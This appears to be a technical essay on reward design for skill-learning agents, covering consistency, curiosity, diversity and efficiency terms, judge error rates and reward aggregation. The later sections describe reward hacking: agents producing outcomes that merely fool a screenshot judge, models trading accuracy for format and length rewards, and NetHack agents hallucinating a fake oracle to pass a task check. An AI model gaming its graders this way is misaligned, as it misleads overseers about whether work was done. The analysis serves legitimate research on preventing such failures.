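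The match becomes a real test when the agent reuses the skill, because the stored descriptor is then a prediction about a run that GPT-4o hasn't seen. But a few successful runs are weak evidence. At 95% confidence, three successes in a row rule out only success rates below about 37%. Ten in a row raise that limit to 74%, and it takes 59 in a row to reach 95%. The Bottom-Up Agent used most of its skills rarely, so even with a perfect judge, most of its descriptors would have been barely tested.

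The test also becomes meaningless if the agent keeps updating the descriptor, because an agent that rewrote it after every run to match the outcome would never record a failure. If a reordered menu made the monument skill start a granary, the descriptor would change to "order a granary" and the score would stay at 1.

When a skill really fails to produce its predicted effect, the agent can repair the clicks or rewrite the sentence that states the prediction, and rewriting is usually much easier. The scoring rule should allow rewriting, since a game update may have permanently changed what the clicks do, but it should treat the result as a new skill with no record of successes.

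Descriptions written afterwards are still a good way to propose skills. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used them in LMA3, an agent that could pick up, cut and cook things in a text-based kitchen for 25 steps per episode. After each episode, ChatGPT read the record and listed up to ten goals that the agent had achieved, whatever it had been trying to do, and the step at which it achieved each one. A separate ChatGPT prompt checked the list. For every goal that passed, LMA3 stored the actions up to that step, keeping the shorter sequence if it already had one for that goal.

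LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct descriptions in 10,000 episodes. It collected many more when the examples in the prompt were elaborate, such as using the oven for the second time, than when they were simple, such as roasting a white onion. Many descriptions can be true of a single run, and the ones chosen determine what the agent will later count as success.

Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 goals, with exact programs to check them. Using those programs to search LMA3's memory, they found sequences that achieved about 98% of the goals. The agent did less well when it relied on its own labels, because it had sometimes achieved a goal but stored the sequence under a different description. The search worked partly because the kitchen always started in the same state and had no randomness, so any sequence that had worked once would work again, which isn't guaranteed for an agent playing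 Civilization V.

### Curiosity rewards the opposite result

The consistency term rewards an agent for correct predictions, unlike the curiosity rewards described earlier with the noisy television, which reward it for wrong ones. *ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applied curiosity to a language-model agent that operates a computer desktop. The agent started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba that reads images, and was told to explore as much as it could in ten steps. At each step it wrote an intent, which explained its next action and its aim, and then the action itself.

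A second network, the world model, predicted the next screen from the current screen and the action. The curiosity reward was

$$r_{\text{world}} = 1 - \text{sim}(s', \hat{s})$$

where $s'$ is the actual next screen, $\hat{s}$ is the predicted one, and $\text{sim}$ is their similarity. Niu and colleagues computed it once for the image and once for the text on the screen. The full reward was

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times \left(r_{\text{inst}} + r_{\text{seq}} + r_{\text{world}} + r_{\text{des}} + r_{\text{inter}}\right)$$

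Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model writes its action in a valid form and 0 otherwise, so an invalid action earns nothing. $r_{\text{inst}}$ measures how much the screen changes straight after the action, and $r_{\text{seq}}$ measures how much the screens before the action differ from those after it. Both are sums of an image part and a text part, like $r_{\text{world}}$. $r_{\text{des}}$ and $r_{\text{inter}}$ reward intents that resemble text on the screen.

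Niu and colleagues then measured how much the screens differed from one another, within episodes and across them, over 20 episodes per model:

| Model | Actions in a valid form | Average diversity of screens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 62% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 96% | 0.43 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, built for screen interfaces | 82% | 0.45 |
| ScreenExplorer, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 0.51 |

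The trained 3-billion-parameter model visited more varied screens than a 72-billion-parameter one. Before training, the smaller model mostly clicked at near-random positions. By the end it could open a browser, go to a news site and read an article. But the diversity measure is close to the reward, since both go up when screens differ, so some of the gain is to be expected. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether the model became better at any task.

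The curiosity reward mattered most at the start. Without it, the model struggled even to write valid actions, and exploration stalled. With the world-model reward alone, the model got past this stage but explored less than with the full reward. Niu and colleagues attribute the early benefit to the curiosity reward increasing the variance of the scores. Their training method compares actions within a batch, so a wider spread of scores gave it clearer differences to learn from.

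They also saw the noisy-television problem when agents got stuck opening video sites or clicking the first news item, which was always new. A consistency score would avoid this because the descriptor "open the first news item" is true whatever the article is about, whereas the world model has to predict every headline. But a consistency score gives the agent no reason to open anything it hasn't opened before.

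The two rewards needn't conflict if an engineer uses curiosity to choose where the agent explores and consistency to choose which of the resulting skills to keep.

### DADS: predictable, and different from other skills

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, put predictability and difference into one formula. Their method, DADS, trains a policy that behaves differently depending on a skill variable $z$, as DIAYN's does. It also trains a second network, $q(s' \mid s, z)$, which estimates the probability of the next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the skill. The reward is

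$$r = \ln \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}$$

The numerator is the probability the network assigns to the observed outcome given this skill. The denominator is the average probability it assigns to the same outcome under $L$ other skills drawn at random. The reward is highest when the outcome is easy to predict from this skill and unlikely under the others.

For example, a skill moves a scout one tile north, and the network predicts that move with probability 0.8 under this skill and 0.1 on average across the sampled skills. The reward is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. If every skill moves the scout north with probability 0.8, the reward is $\ln 1$, or 0, although the outcome is just as predictable. If the scout wanders at random and the move has the same small probability under every skill, the reward is also 0.

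The formula comes from mutual information, which Sharma and colleagues write as

$$I(s'; z \mid s) = H(s' \mid s) - H(s' \mid s, z)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(s' \mid s)$ is large when the skills together lead to many different next states, and $H(s' \mid s, z)$ is small when each skill leads to a predictable one. Training alternates between fitting $q$ to the transitions that occurred and improving the policy under the reward. The numerator uses the network's estimate instead of the true probability, which can only lower the average reward, so a skill receives less reward while the network predicts its effect badly. The approximation in the denominator is not guaranteed to lower the average.

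DIAYN's discriminator predicts the skill from a state, whereas the network in DADS predicts what comes next from the skill, which makes it useful for planning. Given a task, a planner can use $q$ to predict where each of several sequences of skills would lead, score the predicted results, run the first skill of the best sequence, and plan again. If each skill lasts ten steps, a plan of four skills covers 40 steps. A simulated humanoid that had learned several ways of moving without any reward could then follow a series of goal positions without further training.

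An agent can't plan with a skill whose effect it can't predict, which is a good argument for including consistency in a skill library's reward at all. But DADS still uses the task score when its planner chooses between plans.

### The dark room

If an agent gets a reward only for correct predictions, its safest choice is to go where nothing happens. Cognitive scientists call this the dark-room problem. They developed it as an objection to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise the error in its predictions about its own experience. The argument runs as follows:

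1. An agent's only aim is to keep its prediction error as low as possible.
2. A dark, silent, empty room offers almost nothing to mispredict.
3. Going outside exposes the agent to events that it predicts less well.
4. Therefore the agent should find such a room and stay there.

People find long stays in such rooms unbearable, so critics conclude that something besides minimising prediction error must also drive them. For an engineer, this points to a design fault in rewarding consistency alone. A skill that waits for one second, with the descriptor "nothing changes", would get a perfect consistency score nearly every time. The Bottom-Up Agent excludes that skill by requiring a visible change, but opening and closing the same menu is almost as predictable.

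If an agent's only aim is to avoid prediction error, hunger gives it no reason to leave a dark room, even if it will starve there, because it can predict this accurately. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone point out that hunger in a dark room is very predictable, quoting the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

A more serious reply is that a dark room can be surprising. Friston, Thornton and Clark made this argument in 2012, in a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Surprise depends on the agent's model of the world as well as on its senses. A dark room has a low $H(s)$, the variability of sensation, but the theory concerns $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise given the model $m$. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised, although there is little to see. Animals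 that evolved in caves expect darkness and stay there, whereas humans leave because they expect something else.

The theorist in the same conversation gives what I think is the best objection to this reply. If the model can contain any expectation at all, the principle fits every possible behaviour and becomes true by definition. If it can't, the principle again implies that the agent should stay in the dark room. Sun and Firestone compare this problem with one in B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which explained behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any reward, such as imitating the sound of a car, Skinner answered that they were reinforcing themselves. That explanation would fit any behaviour, as would the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will.

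Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, tried to give the self-predictions more content. They argue that agents hold certain optimistic predictions with high confidence, such as that they will be well fed, and act to make them true. Confidence also determines whether an agent acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it. A child who thinks she is brilliant at maths and then does badly may revise that belief, but a hungry person doesn't usually stop expecting food.

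Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, replied that a prediction counts as optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true, so appealing to optimistic predictions brings back the desires that the theory had set out to replace. They also argued that pessimistic predictions are a problem for the theory. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to prevent this, but if predictions pushed people to fulfil them, that person would drink more.

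The point about pessimism also applies to skill libraries. An agent can make "lose the scout" or "let the rival take the city" come true far more reliably than "win the battle", so a consistency term rewards those predictions more.

In the remaining reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising its error over the long run has to learn about the world, so it accepts more surprise now to have less later. In their mathematics, an agent chooses the course of action that minimises expected free energy, which includes a term that rewards seeking out situations likely to change the agent's beliefs. They stress that this term follows from the formalism and wasn't added to rescue the theory. Sun and Firestone answer that this leaves the length of the "long run" open, and that people replay favourite songs and terminally ill patients go on exciting last trips,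 though neither does much to improve later predictions.

The dispute continues. Lundh (2026), reviewing the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, sides with the theory's defenders. He agrees that a person who enters a dark room will turn on the light because that resolves uncertainty. But he has trouble with the idea that preferences are a kind of belief, especially in bacteria.

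Engineers could use these replies to get an artificial agent out of the room, whether or not the theory describes people. One option is to write expectations into the agent's model. An agent built to expect ten cities, and to act on that expectation, has something very close to a task reward for owning ten cities. Another is to reward gaining information, which brings back curiosity or the learning-progress rewards described earlier. A third is the DADS reward, which is 0 for every skill if they all stand still. However, one idle skill among ten distinct ones earns $\ln 10$, the same as each of the others. That seems acceptable, since a single idle skill does little harm to a library.

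### Vague predictions

An agent can make safe predictions by keeping them vague, as well as by doing nothing. Almost any click fulfills the descriptor "the screen will change", so under the simple 0-or-1 score it will usually do better than "the city starts building a monument", which can fail if a rival's pop-up window interrupts.

The remedy is to give a prediction less credit if it would probably have come true anyway. An effect's base rate, $b$, is how often it occurs whatever the agent does, for example across the outcomes of other skills. As an illustration, a correct prediction could earn

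$$\ln\frac{1}{b}$$

If the screen changes 90% of the time anyway, a correct prediction that it will change gets a reward of 0.11, while a correct prediction of an effect with a base rate of 5% gets 3.0. This applies the idea behind the denominator in DADS to predictions written as sentences.

The score must also penalize false predictions, because otherwise an agent can earn reward by making many guesses. Suppose it attaches 20 predictions to one random click, each naming a different building that the city might start next, and each building has a base rate of 5%. One prediction is bound to come true, so the click earns 3.0 on every run even though it doesn't affect what the city builds.

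One way to charge for them is to have the agent state a probability $p$ along with the effect. It earns $\ln(p/b)$ if the effect occurs and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}$ if it doesn't. An agent that knows how often its skill works does best on average by stating that rate honestly. If the skill makes no difference to the effect, the best it can do is state the base rate and earn 0. Here is how three skills fare on average:

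| Skill and descriptor | Base rate | Stated probability | Actual rate | 0-or-1 match | $\ln(1/b)$ when right | With a cost for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any click: "the screen will change" | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The right two clicks: "the city starts a monument" | 5% | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| A random click: "the city starts a monument" | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.15 | −2.65 |

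Without a cost for errors, the random click with the false descriptor outscores the vague but honest one, at 0.15 against 0.09.

To estimate the base rate $b$, the judge has to check each new descriptor against a set of outcomes from other skills, perhaps a hundred of them. An effect with a true base rate of 1% will be missing from a set of that size more than a third of the time. Dividing by a measured rate of zero gives an infinite reward, so the engineer needs to set a minimum value for $b$. The base rate also depends on the situation. Monuments are rare outcomes over a whole game but common ones when the production menu is open, and a skill shouldn't get credit for an outcome that the open menu already made likely.

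The score can also reward rare outcomes that aren't useful. A skill that reliably renames the capital to one particular string of random letters would score higher than the monument skill, just as renamed cities inflate a diversity score.

ScreenExplorer also tried to make an agent's statements more specific, using two rewards for intents. One compared the intent with all the text on the screen before and after the action. The other compared it with the text where the agent clicked. Models trained with these rewards named things on the screen, such as a particular hair dryer or headset, while models trained without them wrote about clicking on one of the bookmarked websites. But an intent can match the text on a page without being true. An intent that names a button scores well even if the button does nothing, because the comparison includes the screen before the click.

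### Errors that the writer and the judge share

The discussion so far assumes that the judge reads the outcome correctly. In the Bottom-Up Agent, GPT-4o chooses the skill, writes its descriptor and judges the result. If it mistakes the granary icon for a monument, it will write "order a monument" and later judge that a monument was ordered. Each run then counts as further evidence for a false descriptor.

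When the same model writes and judges descriptors, the protection from judging depends on whether its mistakes overlap. Suppose the model misreads an outcome 10% of the time at each step. If the mistakes are independent, both steps go wrong in only 1% of cases. If the model misreads the same icons both times, the figure is 10%, and judging adds no protection. Repeating the skill doesn't help, because the icons look the same each time.

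Switching to a judge from a different developer should reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. The judge could also write down what changed between the screens before it sees the descriptor, so that the word "monument" can't influence its account, and then compare the two. Neither measure helps when an unintended effect looks identical to the intended one.

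### How often judges are wrong

Colas and colleagues measured their judge's errors directly. LMA3's ChatGPT prompts ran on a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, so the figures are now history, but they show how to read such measurements. People labelled 100 of the agent's runs, of which 56 were true successes and 44 true failures:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 91% | 9% |
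| True failure | 9% | 91% |

The percentages correspond to about five missed successes and four failures counted as successes. With only 44 failures in the sample, the true rate of false positives could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%.

The judge's 9% error rate was tolerable in that sample because more than half the runs were successes, and about 93% of its positive verdicts were right. An agent clicking at random produces far more failures. If only 50 of 1,000 candidate skills really have the stated effect, a judge with these error rates accepts about 46 of those 50 and about 86 of the other 950, so roughly two thirds of the new library would have false descriptors.

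A second, independent check of the same quality would cut the bad skills from 86 to about 8 while keeping 41 good ones. But if the judge makes the same mistake each time, most of the 86 would pass again. A table of error rates can't show whether the errors are random or systematic. LMA3 used two prompts in a row, one to list the goals and one to check the list, but both ran on the same model.

LMA3 kept only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short sequence that the judge had wrongly accepted could replace a longer one that worked. A missed success did less harm because the agent could achieve the goal again later.

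Today's models read screens and transcripts much better than GPT-3.5 did, so the 9% can't be assumed to hold for them. But by the same arithmetic, even a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would accept about 10 bad skills among the 1,000 candidates, along with at most 50 good ones.

Niu and colleagues ran a small comparison of human and automatic checking. They retrained the original 3-billion-parameter model on selected steps from ScreenExplorer's exploration. In one version, people selected the steps and checked, among other things, that the action had accomplished the stated intent. In the other, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, checked only that the intent named a clear action and target. At two settings, the resulting models' average diversity was 0.53 and 0.55 with human selection, and 0.55 and 0.53 with automatic selection. Dropping the outcome check made no visible difference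 to how widely the model explored. But exploration doesn't depend much on whether intents come true, so the result doesn't show that a skill library could drop the check too.

### Effects that the judge can't see

A judge that compares two screenshots will miss any effect they don't show. ScreenExplorer took its second screenshot one second after each action, so a page that needed three seconds to load looked like a failed click, and the next action could get the credit when the page appeared. Delays can be much longer in Civilization V. The prediction "the production panel shows a monument" comes true at once, but "the city's borders grow faster" may take a dozen turns to confirm, and by then the agent has done many other things.

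This affects which descriptors an agent keeps as well as how it scores them. GPT-4o writes descriptors from the screens it sees, so they refer to immediate, visible effects, which are the ones a judge can confirm. A skill whose benefit comes later, such as fortifying a border city before an attack, gets a descriptor like "the unit's icon changes". That descriptor is accurate and scores highly, but it doesn't record what the skill is for, and neither does anything else in the library.

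ScreenExplorer's $r_{\text{seq}}$ partly remedies this by comparing all the screens before an action with all those after it, which gives the action credit for later changes. But it also gives credit to every other action before the change, including useless ones. Reading the program's internal state would be more exact. Niu and colleagues note that process status and variables would also be suitable measures of the state, but that collecting them would take a lot of engineering. Developers of commercial games may not give access to this data.

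### Agents that mislead their graders

The errors described so far are accidental, but training an agent on favourable verdicts also gives it an incentive to produce outcomes that only look right. For example, it could open an encyclopaedia page with a picture of a monument, and a judge comparing screenshots might accept that the city had built one.

The risk is smaller for an agent like the Bottom-Up Agent, whose model stays fixed. But if the judge wrongly credits a skill with its predicted effect once, it will probably do so every time, and a consistency score will then rate that skill as one of the most reliable in the library.

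## What happens when the terms are added together

Adding the three terms makes sense if each one catches the skills that game the others. Sometimes it does:

| Skill that games one term | Term it games | Term that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The monument clicks plus three pointless ones | Diversity, measured on actions | Efficiency |
| A random click with an invented descriptor | Diversity, measured on descriptors | Consistency, if the judge reads the screen correctly |
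| Any click, described as "the screen will change" | Consistency | Diversity, once the library holds a similar descriptor |
| The stored monument clicks under a new name | Diversity, measured on descriptors | None |
| Each click of a useful routine, stored separately | Efficiency | None |
| An edit that skips the usual backup | Efficiency | Consistency, but only if the descriptor mentions the backup |

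The renamed skill still earns a reward because it is as short as the original and its new descriptor is accurate. The separate clicks still earn rewards because each is short, reliable and different from the others.

Even when one term penalizes a bad skill, a gain in another term can outweigh the penalty. If each extra click subtracts 0.1, the three pointless clicks subtract 0.3, but they still raise the total if they increase the diversity score by more than 0.3.

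### Four candidate skills

Suppose the library already holds the monument skill, and the agent must rank four candidates. The scores below are invented. Diversity compares effects and ranges from 0 to 1. Efficiency is 1 divided by the number of clicks. Consistency is the share of runs in which the judge finds that the effect matches the descriptor.

| Candidate | Diversity | Efficiency | Consistency | Sum | Sum with diversity doubled | Product |
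|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or close the production menu (one click) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 0.30 |
| End the turn (one click) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.20 | 2.70 | 0.35 |
| Select a unit and attack (two clicks) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 0.27 |
| The monument skill, renamed (two clicks) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 |

The menu skill has low diversity because the monument skill opens the same menu as one of its steps. Ending the turn sometimes fails because the game first requires a choice, such as what a city should build. The attack fails when the enemy has moved.

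The menu skill, which does nothing for the player, has the highest plain sum because its perfect scores for efficiency and consistency make up for its low diversity. When the weight on diversity is doubled, the attack scores highest. Ending the turn has the highest product, because a very low score on any term pulls the product down.

An engineer can make any of the three skills win by changing the weights in the sum. With a diversity weight below 1.5 the menu skill wins, and above 1.5 the attack wins. If the engineer doubles the weights on both diversity and efficiency, ending the turn wins with 3.7, against 3.6 for the menu skill and 3.4 for the attack. To choose the weights, the engineer has to know which skill should win, which the missing task reward would have indicated.

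Multiplying the terms gives the renamed duplicate a score of 0, but it can do the same to the attack. If the judge scores only one run, the attack gets 0 for consistency 40% of the time, which makes its product 0 whatever its other scores. The product also works only if every term is positive. With the earlier efficiency formula, −0.1 per action, the attack's product is −0.108 and the renamed duplicate's is 0, so the duplicate ranks first and the attack last.

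What the diversity term compares matters more here than which formula combines the terms. If it compares descriptors, the renamed duplicate scores 0.9 on diversity. With the other scores unchanged, the duplicate then ranks first under all three formulas, with 2.35, 3.25 and 0.43. It has the same diversity and efficiency scores as the attack and a higher consistency score, so any formula that rises with each term must rank it above the attack.

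### The totals that SAG-Agent published

Tang and colleagues published total rewards for several skills in SAG-Agent but did not break them down into the four terms. Their evaluation prompt suggests a breakdown. In it, GPT-4o judges progress and the match with the descriptor, answering yes or no for each. If each yes is worth 1, a skill that gets both and lands on a known state earns 2 plus the 0.015 novelty reward, or 2.015. The rest of its total would have to come from the state-value term, which is the gain in total arrow weight from the old state to the new one.

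| Skill | Game | Published total | Remainder after 2.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advance Turn" | Civilization V | 2.038 | 0.023 |
| "Move Worker" | Civilization V | 2.053 | 0.038 |
| "Attack and Select Strategy" | Slay the Spire | 2.086 | 0.071 |
| "Ironclad Strike Sequence" | Slay the Spire | 2.114 | 0.099 |
| "Quick Attack Sequence" | Slay the Spire | 2.480 | 0.465 |

This breakdown is an inference. The first four totals don't fit reaching a new state, which would add 0.985 to the novelty reward. A new state has no arrows leaving it, so the total would be 3 minus the weight of the arrows leaving the old state, and that weight would have to be between 0.886 and 0.962. By the published formula, one arrow weighs at most 0.73 and two weigh at least 1.0, so no number of arrows fits. The "Quick Attack Sequence" could have reached a new state, since its total requires a weight of only 0.52.

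The first four totals also fit one yes verdict and a move to a state with two more arrows, but that would have to happen four times in a row. The two-verdict explanation is simpler, though it isn't exact. "Advance Turn" changed no measurable part of the screen, so the agent may well have treated the old and new screens as the same state. The state-value term would then be 0, and the extra 0.023 would be unexplained.

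If the inference is right, GPT-4o gave "Advance Turn" and the strike sequence the same scores, so the strike sequence's total was 0.076 higher because of the map, which mostly records what the agent has done before. The agent never had to choose between these two skills because they belong to different games, but it does have to choose between "Advance Turn" and "Move Worker", whose totals differ by only 0.015.

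The prompt also instructs GPT-4o to answer no on progress if an action is only preparatory, and to default to no. A setup move on familiar screens would therefore earn about 1.015 plus the state-value term, one point less than ending the turn. It would take about two extra arrows in the state-value term to close that gap. Opening an unfamiliar menu could earn 1 for matching its descriptor and 1 for novelty, for a total of 2.000 before the state-value term, almost as much as a move that advances the game.

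Tang and colleagues tried different weights for the two map terms in Slay the Spire. Equal weights gave 16 floors and a score of 112. Doubling the novelty reward gave 16 floors and a score of 102, and doubling the state-value reward gave 13 floors and a score of 87. The table gives one figure per setting, so the 10-point gap between the first two scores could easily be due to chance. They didn't vary the weights on GPT-4o's verdicts.

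### Training on a fixed sum

A fixed sum can do much more damage when developers train a model on it. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on maths problems using the sum of three rewards, each from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. The model learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were usually wrong. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length rewards together must have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2.

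The three rewards were sound individually, but their sum can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. A wrong answer with the right format and length earns 2, while a correct answer with neither earns 1. Format and length are also easier to learn than correctness, so most of the model's attempts soon had the right format and length but the wrong answer. With few correct answers left for comparison, training could do little to steer the model back toward them.

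Yuan and colleagues tested several weightings on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, averaging over three sets of competition-style problems:

| Version | Correct answers | Format score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6% |
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy weighted twice as heavily as each other reward | 45.9% | 97.2% |
| Weights that adjust during training | 60.7% | 70.2% |

Doubling the relative weight on accuracy helped, but the model still ended up worse than before training. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, a wrong answer with the right format and length earns 1.5, the same as a correct answer with neither. The adjustable version moves weight towards rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving.

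A fixed sum doesn't always do harm. The same equal weights raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the ratings, which came from another model, mostly rose together, and adjusting the weights added only about half a point out of 100. The terms in a skill reward are less likely to rise together, because a longer skill has more ways to differ from the others and a skill that does something dramatic has more ways to fail.

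*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions using a search tool. The reward added points for correctness and for basing answers on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for tool calls, repeated searches and badly formed actions. By step 1,000 of training, the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with answers running past the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

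Verma concludes that adding the rewards together is itself the problem, since each term adds reward whether or not the answer is right, and changing the weights only changes which term can be exploited. The remedy was to make the other rewards depend on correctness. But Yuan and colleagues' version with adjustable weights was still a sum, and it beat the untrained model. Both remedies need a correctness reward among the terms. If the terms were only diversity, efficiency and consistency, adjustable weights would favour whichever proxy was lagging, and none of the three measures whether a skill is useful.

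Agents that keep their model fixed avoid the worst of this but can still have a related problem. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that a single target for a weighted sum encourages reward hacking when the highest attainable reward differs between prompts. SAG-Agent removes a skill if its total falls below a fixed threshold, but the attainable total also differs between screens. A threshold of 1.5 would remove good skills on a screen where only preparation is possible, and might keep mediocre ones in the middle of a battle.

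### Rewards that were harmless alone

Terms that work well separately can also lead an agent astray together. An early example comes from Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*. They trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game that describes many events in short text messages. Meta's Llama 2, a language model, read pairs of messages and said which it preferred. From these preferences Klissarov and colleagues trained a network that gave each message a score, $r_\phi$. The intrinsic reward was

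$$r_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi \geq \epsilon] \cdot \frac{r_\phi}{N^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode, $\beta$ controls how quickly repeats lose value, and the first factor removes any message that scores below the threshold $\epsilon$. This multiplies a judge's opinion by a novelty factor, so a novel event that the judge dislikes earns nothing. The agent then received a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own task reward.

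Agents trained on only the intrinsic reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They also survived longer and killed more monsters.

In the hardest task, the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, yet they almost never left the first level. They had learned to wait for a monster called the yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. If the agent then survived long enough without attacking, a nearby monster would eventually look like the oracle, and the program that checked the task would record a success.

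Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour lead to bad behaviour when combined. The flaw was in the task reward, because its checking program couldn't distinguish a hallucinated oracle from a real one. The agent learned from the intrinsic reward to survive for the thousands of turns it needed to exploit that flaw.

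The outcome was also sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's prompt with little change in meaning, the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the oracle instead. Testing only the second prompt would not have revealed the problem.

The terms used to reward a skill library could combine in the same way. Consistency alone gives an agent no reason to look for the encyclopaedia page whose picture of a monument fools the judge. Diversity alone might lead the agent there, but it wouldn't reward the page as a reliable way to build monuments. With both terms, diversity helps the agent find the page and consistency keeps giving it the top score.

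### Bonuses that can't change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses an engineer can safely add to a task reward. Their bonus uses a potential, $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Whatever the potential, adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved a converse: if a bonus doesn't have this form, there are environments in which it makes a worse policy come out best.

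Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate it with a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, the cyclist can earn more than 100 by riding back and forth and never arriving. The potential-based version also takes away 3 points for each move back, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, when a simulated cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius because the experimenters rewarded it for approaching the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away.

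The theorem's protection disappears as guidance when there is no task reward. For any policy $\pi$, the bonus changes the expected total from state $s$ by the same amount:

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

Without a task reward, $V_\pi(s)$ is 0 for every policy, so every policy has the same total, $-\Phi(s)$. For example, suppose the open production menu has a potential of 3, the closed menu has a potential of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Opening the menu earns $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. Closing it on the next step earns −3, or −2.7 after discounting. The total is 0, the same as for an agent that never opens the menu.

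Without a task reward, a bonus can't provide both safety and guidance. A potential-based bonus can't mislead the agent, but it also can't rank one policy above another. Diversity, efficiency and consistency do rank policies, so the theorem doesn't protect against wrong rankings. Researchers have since found ways to convert other bonuses, including intrinsic rewards, into a potential-based form, but the conversion only helps if there is a task reward to preserve.

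SAG-Agent's state-value term can mislead the agent, just as any other bonus can, even though it looks potential-based and Tang and colleagues describe it that way. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises its total reward over a whole run and that the potential doesn't change as the agent learns. SAG-Agent instead credits each skill with the reward from its own step, so the gain from entering a well-connected state and the loss from leaving it go to different skills and never cancel. The potential also changes whenever the agent adds an arrow. If the agent enters a state worth 1.0, adds an arrow of weight 0.5 there and returns to where it started, it loses 0.5 over the round trip.

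### When a proxy can't be gamed

Without a task reward, the best an engineer can hope for is a proxy that never prefers a worse policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defined this property exactly. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

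$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may miss a difference that matters or see one that doesn't, but it never gets the order backwards.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

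The first proxy fails as soon as the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, earns 0.6 from both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't change this. If the set of policies is finite, though, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward.

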